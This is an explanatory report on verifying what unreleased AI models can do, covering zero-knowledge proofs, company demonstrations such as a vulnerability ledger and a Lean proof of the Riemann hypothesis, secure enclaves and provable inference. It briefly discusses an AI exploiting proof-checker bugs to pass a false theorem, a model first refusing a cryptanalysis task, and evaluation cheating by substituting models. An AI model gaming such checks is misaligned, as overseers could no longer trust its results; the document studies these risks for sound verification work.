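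The cryptographers' solution is to make the verifier prove that he already knows the answer, without revealing it, before the prover responds. In the graph test, he sends his question along with many pairs of graphs. Each pair contains one scrambled copy of each original, in random order. The prover chooses some of the pairs at random, and the verifier reveals how he made both copies in each, which shows that he built them properly. For each remaining pair, he shows that his question matches one of the two copies, without saying which original that copy came from. A verifier who doesn't know which original his question came from can pass only if he correctly guesses in advance which pairs the prover will choose. For six-node graphs the protocol uses 36 pairs, so his chance of guessing correctly is about one in 69 billion.

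Yung's factoring test includes the same step, and he had a commercial use in mind. A customer trying out a decryption machine before buying it shouldn't be able to use the trial to decrypt messages. An AI developer would have the same worry about a government that tested its model on an unsolved weapons problem.

The fix restricts the verifier to questions he can already answer. Hard questions with known answers are easy to make in factoring, where anyone can multiply two primes, but few other subjects are so convenient. The most persuasive questions for a superintelligence would be ones that no human can answer, and a verifier can't prove he knows the answers to those. For an open conjecture, the developer could instead use Blum's method to prove that it had a proof, revealing only that the conjecture is true. For a new drug or a better engine, the verifier would probably need to see and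 test the result, so the developer would have to reveal it.

### Checking for a quantum computer

The closest worked-out parallel to proving superintelligence comes from quantum computing. A quantum computer stores information in states that can combine many possibilities, and it can solve some problems much faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. A customer who uses one over the internet may wonder whether an ordinary computer is sending the replies. In *A Cryptographic Test of Quantumness and Certifiable Randomness from a Single Quantum Device* (2018), Zvika Brakerski and four colleagues devised a way for the customer to check using only an ordinary computer.

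The test relies on a function in which every output comes from exactly two inputs. The verifier has a secret key that lets him find both inputs for any output. Without the key, finding two inputs that share an output is too hard in practice. A quantum machine can apply the function to a combination of all possible inputs, then measure the output and report it, which leaves the machine holding a combination of the two matching inputs. The verifier then chooses at random whether to ask for one of the two inputs or for the result of a different measurement, which must satisfy an equation that involves both inputs. He uses the key to check the answer.

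A quantum computer can answer either question, but measuring it to get one answer destroys the quantum state needed for the other. If an ordinary program could reliably answer either question, someone could save a copy after it reported the output, ask one question, then restore the copy and ask the other. That would yield both answers for the same output, and cryptographers have strong reasons to think no ordinary program can produce both. Like the extractor, this argument relies on rewinding, which works on ordinary programs but not on quantum states.

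An ordinary program can always supply an input and guess the solution to the equation, which gives it a 75 percent chance of passing each round. It would pass all 48 rounds about once in a million attempts. Real quantum machines make mistakes too, so a practical verifier would check whether the success rate is clearly above 75 percent over many rounds.

The test lets a weak machine check what kind of machine is at the other end, without opening it or being able to do what it does. Anyone verifying a superintelligence would badly want to do the same. But the test depends on a precise mathematical boundary between quantum and ordinary computers, and on a task that lies on one side of it. Nobody has found a task that a generally intelligent machine could do and a collection of narrow programs provably could not.

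### Money and tricks

Every definition of proved ability begins with an exact problem and a way to draw examples of it, but general intelligence has neither. Much narrower claims face the same difficulty. Los Alamos National Laboratory suggested in 2021 that the United States might want to prove that it can defend itself against a class of cyber weapon without revealing how. Michael Dixon, a scientist there, said that practical uses of zero-knowledge proofs depend on "really understanding precisely what you are trying to prove in the first place".

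Even when the problem is exact, passing the test doesn't show where the ability came from. Bellare and Goldreich say the prover in their examples needs either enormous computing resources or secret information that makes the problem easy. Their test doesn't distinguish between the two, and it wouldn't distinguish a new shortcut from great intelligence either. For example, comparing graphs was a famously difficult problem in theory until 2015, when the mathematician László Babai announced a far faster method.

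Recent factoring records show what money and engineering can do. RSA numbers are products of two large primes, published as challenges to show how secure a common form of encryption is. The record had stood since February 2020 at RSA-250, which has 829 bits. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) records that Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on September 3, 2026. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 on September 19. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that both men used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to graphics chips and run it on otherwise idle machines.

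By the standard formula for the best published factoring method, an 896-bit number takes only about seven times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, enough to increase sevenfold in less than two years. An observer who saw only the factors might therefore have suspected a mathematical breakthrough when none was needed. The agents' programming was an achievement, but an observer could not have detected it from the factors.

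A verifier could rule out brute force by asking for much larger numbers. Weis thought that many organizations with large stocks of graphics chips could now break 1024-bit keys, so a test at that size would be too easy. At 2048 bits, the same formula gives roughly 200 billion times as much work as the 2020 record. A prover that factored such numbers in an hour would have something far beyond the published methods, but it might be a large quantum computer. Such a machine could factor them with an algorithm known since 1994 and might have no other notable ability.

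## How have companies shown what their unreleased models can do?

AI companies have used simpler methods than zero-knowledge proofs. They publish an unreleased model's output, or a cryptographic commitment to output they will publish later, and outsiders judge that output while the model stays private.

### A gold-medal score

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The model solved five of the six problems, which are worth seven points each, and this was just enough for a gold medal. According to OpenAI, it worked under contest conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no internet access. Three former medalists graded the proofs for OpenAI, and the company published the proofs online.

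The Olympiad's organizers said they could not confirm how much compute a company had used, whether people had been involved, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Official Olympiad graders had marked its answers, but DeepMind pointed out that they had not reviewed its system.

The proofs can't rule out human help, because dozens of teenagers had won gold medals on the same problems. The problems had also been public for a few days before OpenAI's announcement, so a few former contestants could have written the proofs, though nothing suggests that they did. The proofs also don't show how many attempts the model made. It might have written one solution to each problem, or ten thousand from which another program picked the best.

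### Software flaws that had to stay secret

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose most striking results it could not safely publish. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that this general-purpose language model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected industry partners and open-source developers, so that they could start repairing important software before similar models became widely available.

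Finding unreported software flaws is a good test of a model, because the model can't have memorized them. But publishing a flaw before it is fixed also shows attackers how to exploit it. As of April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws Anthropic had found.

Outsiders could examine the few flaws that maintainers had repaired. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Mythos Preview found that OpenBSD didn't check where a reported stretch began. An attacker could claim a starting point about two billion positions out of range, which made the arithmetic overflow. OpenBSD then treated that starting point as both below the gap and above everything received so far. It deleted the only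 gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed. A programmer can confirm each step from the source code.

Carlini and colleagues published hash commitments for some of the flaws they couldn't describe. They promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

Skeptics complained that this left the company as the main source of evidence about its own product. They also objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws was an extrapolation. Human experts had reviewed only 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of those. Carlini and colleagues conceded that withholding details made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

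### The vulnerability ledger

Anthropic (2026) now keeps its commitments in a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on November 2. Each entry starts as a hash of one finding's details, and Anthropic adds information in stages:

1. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer, outsiders see only the hash and a commitment date.
2. Once Anthropic has sent its report, the entry also shows the finding's status, its discovery date and any severity ratings.
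3. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the details behind the hash, including the name of the software and the type of flaw.

If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the finding's hash stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. Readers can count these entries, so Anthropic can't reveal its successes and drop the rest unnoticed.

The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records, and a date can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. To check when a commitment appeared, a skeptic needs an independent copy of the page from that time. The April promise also sets no deadline for findings still waiting for human review, because the countdown to disclosure starts only when Anthropic reports a flaw.

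The totals on November 2 show how far the checking had progressed:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models had found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that maintainers had received reports of | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 629 |

The complaint about the 198 reviews is therefore much weaker now. Outside firms have examined more than thirty times as many findings and judged 94.2 percent of them real. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious. The rate also covers flaws of every severity, including some that other people had already reported and some that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without having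 the firms check them.

Patches are better evidence, since maintainers have little reason to fix flaws that don't exist, and Anthropic calls them a more reliable measure of impact. The 629 patches cover about 12 percent of the reported flaws and less than 2 percent of all candidates. The share may be low because maintainers are slow or because many of the flaws don't matter much.

Public catalogs of security flaws contain 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories for the findings, and some flaws have both. One record describes a FreeBSD flaw that lets an attacker run code remotely without logging in, which fits an exploit that Carlini and colleagues described in April. Another describes a way to forge the certificates that identify servers to wolfSSL, an encryption library. The early claims that serious flaws existed were therefore broadly right, although the public records still cover only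 a small part of the findings.

The ledger is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview in particular, because its totals also include flaws that other Claude models found. In April, Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview directly with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, though Anthropic ran this comparison itself. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

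### Luck and the cost of checking

A thousand runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A company that mentioned only the successful run could make the discovery look hundreds of times cheaper than it was. The model would still be able to find such flaws, and because testing software can confirm a crash automatically, its owner can tolerate many failed runs.

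Successes are harder to recognize in some other fields. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had improved two attacks on cryptographic algorithms, for about $100,000 each. The improved attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Anthropic published code that demonstrates this attack.

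The other attack was on AES, a standard cipher, weakened to seven of its ten rounds. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best attack known before, but nobody can run it, because the attacker would need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Mythos Preview found it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. For such work, a model that was right once in a thousand tries would be almost useless, since people would have to study all thousand answers.

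Anthropic also described the human help in unusual detail. The model at first refused to try, saying that AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher told it to look for new ideas and, over the next three days, sent three substantive prompts, mostly urging it not to settle for something easier. Anthropic published these prompts and the model's reasoning at the moment of discovery. Outsiders still have to trust Anthropic's statement that nobody gave further hints.

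### The origin of the curve seeds

The next case concerned the origin of the "seed" numbers behind the elliptic curves in a US standard adopted in 2000. These curves are mathematical objects that now protect much internet traffic. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Outsiders had long asked about this, and some suspected that the agency had chosen the seeds to create a secret weakness. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier.

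On October 16, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had solved the puzzle in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, which makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. Human searchers had followed an agency employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Valsorda reproduced the result and announced it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

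A coincidence is practically impossible. Each seed is 160 bits long, so there are about 10⁴⁸ possibilities. If the clock counted in seconds, 32 years would contain only about a billion starting values, and the chance that any of them would produce a given seed by accident is less than one in 10³⁸. Anyone who runs the generator and gets the published seeds can be sure the explanation is right without trusting Anthropic or Valsorda.

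The seeds don't show who found the explanation, since a person who guessed the right generator could have run the same search on an ordinary computer. Readers have to rely on Anthropic's account that the work took half an hour and involved no human hints. Anthropic also chose which success to announce, and it may have given the model a hundred old puzzles and got a useful answer to only one.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

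On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) reported that he had worked with Claude and had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved. He released the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

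Volunteers checked it within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the four things they confirmed:

- The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
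- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the one in Mathlib.
- The reasoning is valid. Several proof checkers in different programming languages accepted the exported proof, which could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

One checker might have been enough in earlier years. But AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and in 2026 people found several in proof checkers, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. Some worried that an AI system told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead. Breitner had not seen a system do this unless somebody had asked it to, but he built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. His checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks on university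 computers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed. He published his scripts so that others could run the checks again.

None of this identifies the system Alpöge used. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge without mentioning Claude, and the Straits Times and Rubinstein both credit "Claude" without giving a version. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased research version failed to prove the hypothesis that summer, but raised the share of the relevant zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Alpöge may have used that version, a later one or a public model.

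Alpöge was open about his own part. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that "I guided us to the right situation" before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the advances begins on October 6 with a result announced by OpenAI. The credit therefore belongs to Claude and a professional mathematician, with some help from a rival company's published work.

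The proof's length shows that people didn't write it all by hand. If a skilled person could write a hundred lines of Lean a day, 17 million lines would take 170,000 days. Anthropic would have needed almost 4,000 such people to finish in the 45 days between OpenAI's result and the release. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) says the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code that humans had ever written. But this argument applies only to the code. The central ideas would fit on far fewer pages, and a person could have supplied any of them.

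An earlier proof had already caused a dispute about where it came from. On September 8, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Lean confirmed that proof too. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems, and a dispute over credit followed. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* mentions rumors about the proof's origin, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. A proof checker can't settle the dispute, because it accepts any valid proof regardless of who wrote it.

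### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks five kinds of public evidence by how little an outsider has to trust anyone about the result itself.

| Evidence | Does it exclude human help? | Does it exclude lucky successes? | Does it exclude a narrow tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results anyone can check | Only if people could not have produced so much so fast | Only if others had named the target in advance | No |
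| Commitments opened later | No | Partly, if the company must account for every entry | No |
| Tests graded by outsiders | Only if they also supervise the work | Only if they count every attempt | Only if the questions cover many fields |
| Partners' testimony | Mostly, if partners use the model themselves | Mostly, if they report failures too | Mostly, if they bring varied work |
| The company's word | No | No | No |

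Checkable results are the strongest evidence because readers don't have to trust the company. Commitments are equally strong only after the company opens them. Outside grading is weaker because readers must trust the graders' judgment, and OpenAI chose the graders in its Olympiad case. Partners may have commercial reasons to soften their criticism, especially if the company can withdraw their access.

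The best defense against suspicions of selection was the choice of the Riemann hypothesis. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued that one could reasonably suspect earlier systems of solving famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. This explanation is much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had for decades named solving it as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Anthropic had also reported the failed attempt in August. The experts had not expected success so soon. Williams reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another problem on the same million-dollar prize list by the end of the year.

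It is harder to rule out that the model is a narrow tool. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything a computer can test conclusively, including improvements to AI. Williams considers the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still "struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast". The public evidence fits both views, since software flaws, ciphers and theorems all have answers that somebody can check. A superintelligence would also have to be good at diplomacy and military planning, where a company can't publish an answer that strangers could conclusively verify.

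### From the result to the system

The table's order nearly reverses if we ask about the system instead of the result. A partner who gives Mythos Preview a private program at three in the morning and gets a correct analysis within minutes has good reason to believe that a machine did the work. The partner can then test the system's range with a contract or a chemistry problem. A reader of a published proof can't run these tests. But even the partner can't tell whether a single model answers every question.

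These demonstrations have therefore established remarkable abilities, and in the Riemann case a machine must have done a very large part of the work. They haven't shown that one particular model did the work alone, or that it could do it again. Companies could partly address this with little effort. Before an attempt, a company could publish a hash of the list of problems, the name of the model, the number of tries and the planned human role, and afterwards publish the whole list, including the failures. That would reveal selective reporting if the company kept to its plan, but someone outside the company would have to watch the runs to know that it did.

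## Can outsiders test a system without being able to take it?

An evaluator who sets the questions doesn't have to rely on the successes a company chooses to announce. But the evaluator then has to keep the questions secret too, because a test loses most of its value once the developer has seen it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the problem to an exam whose questions a student has glimpsed beforehand.

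Leaks of test questions are often accidental, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text that can include the questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites an earlier study that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Some questions are also dangerous to circulate, since a thorough test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons is partly a guide to what a weapon-maker needs to know. The evaluator therefore wants to hide the questions from the developer, who also wants to keep the model's weights from the evaluator.

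### Remote access and site visits

Evaluators usually test a system remotely. They send questions over the internet and read the answers, as customers would, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can read every question, so evaluators must trust its promise not to keep them. A company can break that promise by accident, for instance if an engineer later trains a model on old usage records.

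The evaluator must also trust that the named model is the one answering. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could secretly save money, such as substituting a smaller model or skipping some of the advertised model's layers. A developer that wanted to prove its strength would instead cheat to make its system look more capable, by using hidden experts or submitting the best of many attempts.

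Testing the system at the developer's premises removes some of these doubts. The evaluators can disconnect the machines from the outside world so that no other model or remote expert can help, although this is harder if the system fills an entire data center. The developer has to trust the evaluators not to smuggle anything out, and the evaluators still have to type their questions into the developer's hardware.

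Sending the evaluator a copy of the weights would keep the test questions fully secret but leave the weights almost unprotected. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received a readable copy of a leading model's weights for this purpose. Some evaluators, mostly those with close ties to the developer, do get direct access to weights for particular safety tests. Government testers may get less access. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute receive no information about how companies train their top models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

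### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a program while hiding its contents from the machine's operator. Two parties can each send secrets into it and receive only a result they agreed on. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that reads two numbers, outputs which is larger and then deletes everything. Each millionaire checks that the enclave is running exactly that program before sending a balance.

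The check relies on attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about which program it is running:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate vouching for that key.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh encryption key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who removes the memory finds only scrambled data.
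3. Each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control, and the chip signs the resulting list of hashes.
4. Each party compares the signed hashes with those of software it has inspected. It also sends the chip a random number, which must appear in the signed statement, so that nobody can replay an old one.

The hashes tie the enclave's program to the published source code only if outsiders can build exactly the same files from that code. Otherwise, outsiders know that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one.

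A test of a language model is harder to arrange than the millionaires' comparison, because neither side wants to show all of its code. The developer's code may contain trade secrets, and the evaluator's may reveal how it grades answers. Trask and colleagues describe a method that lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only operations on an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. No operation on the list can send data out of the enclave, so the other side can accept the hidden code without reading it.

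OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, first tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's questions, so no real secrets were at risk. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

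*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of running a model in Amazon's enclaves, which used ordinary processors without graphics chips. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, produced 1.84 tokens a second there, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip. Most of that 48-fold difference came from the slower processors, and the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. Graphics chips now have enclaves too, and Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate that these add less than 5 percent to the computation.

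The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model, which ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) brought questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

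The questions were less well protected than this suggests. Gemini's code used proprietary operations that the engineers couldn't replace within the project, so they couldn't check all of it against an approved list, and AVERI went ahead knowing this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to make cheating impossible unless the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer collude, but here Google was both the cloud operator and the company under test. The enclave still protected the questions better than ordinary remote access, which would have given them to Google automatically, because Google would have had to subvert its own security system to read them.

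The method also can't yet handle the largest models. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so just storing a model with a trillion one-byte weights takes at least 13 of them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers, describes current enclaves as typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale. Spreading a model over many chips also creates new leaks, since the timing of messages between chips may reveal something about the model's design.

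### How enclaves fail

Experienced companies make mistakes with enclaves. Meta built a system for WhatsApp that processes users' messages with AI inside enclaves, where Meta is not supposed to be able to read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security firm found 28 problems in the system. Eight could have let attackers get around the privacy protections. One general lesson was never to trust data that the signed hashes don't cover.

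Enclaves also give only limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine, so its location matters. A developer hosting the machine could attack the enclave to read the questions or forge a result, while an evaluator hosting it could take the weights the same way. A neutral site with tamper-evident enclosures would help both sides. The workshop account expresses doubt about attestation from a data center that a hostile state controls, and it suggests adding physical measurements from outside.

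Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people who distrust one manufacturer can rely on another's signature. But every enclave receives a copy of the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any one design is enough to expose them, so each added manufacturer increases the risk.

### Proving which model answered

With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produce that answer to the question. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) extended this from single answers to whole tests. A developer can prove every answer in a test, or keep the answers private and prove only the overall score. The language models in the paper's demonstration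 were tiny, because proving an answer took so much more computation than producing it.

Proving inference is now feasible for much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on November 2. The table compares it with three other systems. The first two times come from *DiFR* (2025) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the last two from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*.

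| System | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler (2025) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds for one token |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | about 9 seconds for each 1,024 tokens |

The systems ran on different hardware, and their proofs don't cover quite the same things. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it takes less computation to prove than its size suggests. In Solberg's own comparison, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and per token.

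Proving an answer is still much slower than computing it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as to compute them. Song puts FlashProve's slowdown at 71 to 93 times, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range. Few customers would pay that much extra for every message, but an evaluator could easily pay it for an exam. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving a thousand answers of that length would cost $64 and take one graphics chip about 26 hours.

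Sable would not suit a secret model, however, because its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. FlashProve's proofs do hide the weights, but each covers at most 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 750 words. By default, a proof checks only the token that follows such a passage, though an optional setting checks a whole reply less strictly. A model may need millions of tokens for a difficult piece of research, and each token depends on those before it, so nobody could yet use FlashProve to prove the whole computation.

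The proofs these systems produce also apply to a slightly altered version of the model. AI chips normally use rounded decimal arithmetic, in which even the order of additions can change the result, but a proof needs exact whole numbers, so FlashProve and Sable convert the model first. With FlashProve, the converted model's top-ranked next token differed from the original's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. With Sable, it differed at 13.7 percent of positions.

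Song objects that a company serving the original model can't always prove its real answers this way. Song instead leaves the original model unchanged and proves only randomly chosen pieces of its computation, allowing for normal rounding errors. This catches wholesale substitution, because nearly every piece would then be wrong. But by design, the default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes an even lighter check, which takes milliseconds rather than zkLLM's 388 seconds. The developer commits to a record of the whole computation, then reveals one path through it, but this exposes the weights along that path.

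Companies' demonstrations have left open whether a machine produced the answer and, if so, whether it was one particular model. A full proof would settle both. The developer must commit to the weights before it sees the test questions, or it could train the model on the answers. The proof must also cover the model's entire input, because people could have written the answer into a hidden instruction. Such a proof keeps the weights secret, but the developer's machines need access to each question to answer it, so the evaluator must keep writing new ones.

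### What a test gives away

A pass or fail verdict reveals at most one bit of information. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights contains 8 trillion bits. A dishonest evaluator could write a test that passes or fails depending on one chosen bit of the weights, then repeat it for each of the other bits. At one test per second, copying all the weights would take about 250,000 years.

More detailed results carry more information. A score out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most 17 bits, so a thousand 500-token answers carry at most about 8 million bits in total, a millionth of the size of the weights. Yampolskiy's test with 100 billion image descriptions would produce enough text to hold the weights about 200 times, although ordinary descriptions would not encode them.

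A training idea is far smaller. A sentence of 100 characters takes at most 800 bits, so the same dishonest program could send it out in 800 verdicts, or in a few dozen scores with many decimal places. The defenses are to round the scores, limit the number of runs and keep notes about training out of the enclave, since the model doesn't need them to answer questions. Ideas can also leak without a dishonest program. Tartaglia feared that a single solved equation would reveal his rule, and in the 2024 enclave trial the outside researcher could see the model's entire design. Song shows that if a system's failures to produce a proof depend on the hidden computation, an observer with enough queries can learn something about the model.

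Answers are more useful to a rival than their size in bits suggests, because the rival doesn't need the original weights to get a similar model. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on another's answers. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Google model. They used these examples to train an existing model with 32 billion parameters, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and it then beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The student had already learned most of the mathematics, so the examples only had to teach it to reason at greater length.

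A rival with a strong model of its own could therefore learn a lot from the transcript of one ordinary test. A developer can reduce this risk by withholding the model's reasoning or releasing only scores. In the Gemini trial, however, AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them. Distillation on a commercial scale uses far more material than one test provides. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A thousand-question test adds little to what a company already exposes by selling access to a model, but it may be the first time an unreleased model is exposed at all.

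A thief who steals the weights doesn't need to do any of this. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND (2024) defined five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. They thought reaching that level would take much more investment and help from national security agencies. In May 2025, Anthropic described limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte would take almost 12 days to steal, which gives security staff time to notice. But Anthropic did not claim that its protections would stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

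Companies and governments are still working on how to protect weights from theft. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* proposes using enclaves for everyday service, which would help protect both the weights and customers' messages. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a joint research program by a ministry, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, and warns that strong protection for weights must not make systems too slow or unreliable. Letting outsiders run a careful test probably adds little to the risk of theft. Announcing the result may add more, because capable thieves would then know which developer to target.

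### What a low score means

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes the test's organizers, who verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. An evaluator who had tried only the standard setup would have underestimated the model's score by nearly 30 points, and even the perfect score is only a lower bound on its ability.

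Strict secrecy makes good elicitation harder. Evaluators usually improve a setup by reading the model's failures and trying again, but in an enclave both sides must approve each new version of the code. At 28 minutes an approval, fifty versions would take more than 23 hours of meetings. In the trial by Schnabl and colleagues, the compressed model answered 51.4 percent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, against 58.9 percent for the uncompressed one. Excluding answers that the grading program couldn't parse raised its score to 57.4 percent. Formatting errors probably caused much of the apparent weakness, and a person looking at the answers would have spotted them immediately.

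High scores on standard tests can also mislead. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) compared two models that were roughly tied on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Epoch gave them tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and neither model met the standard on any task.

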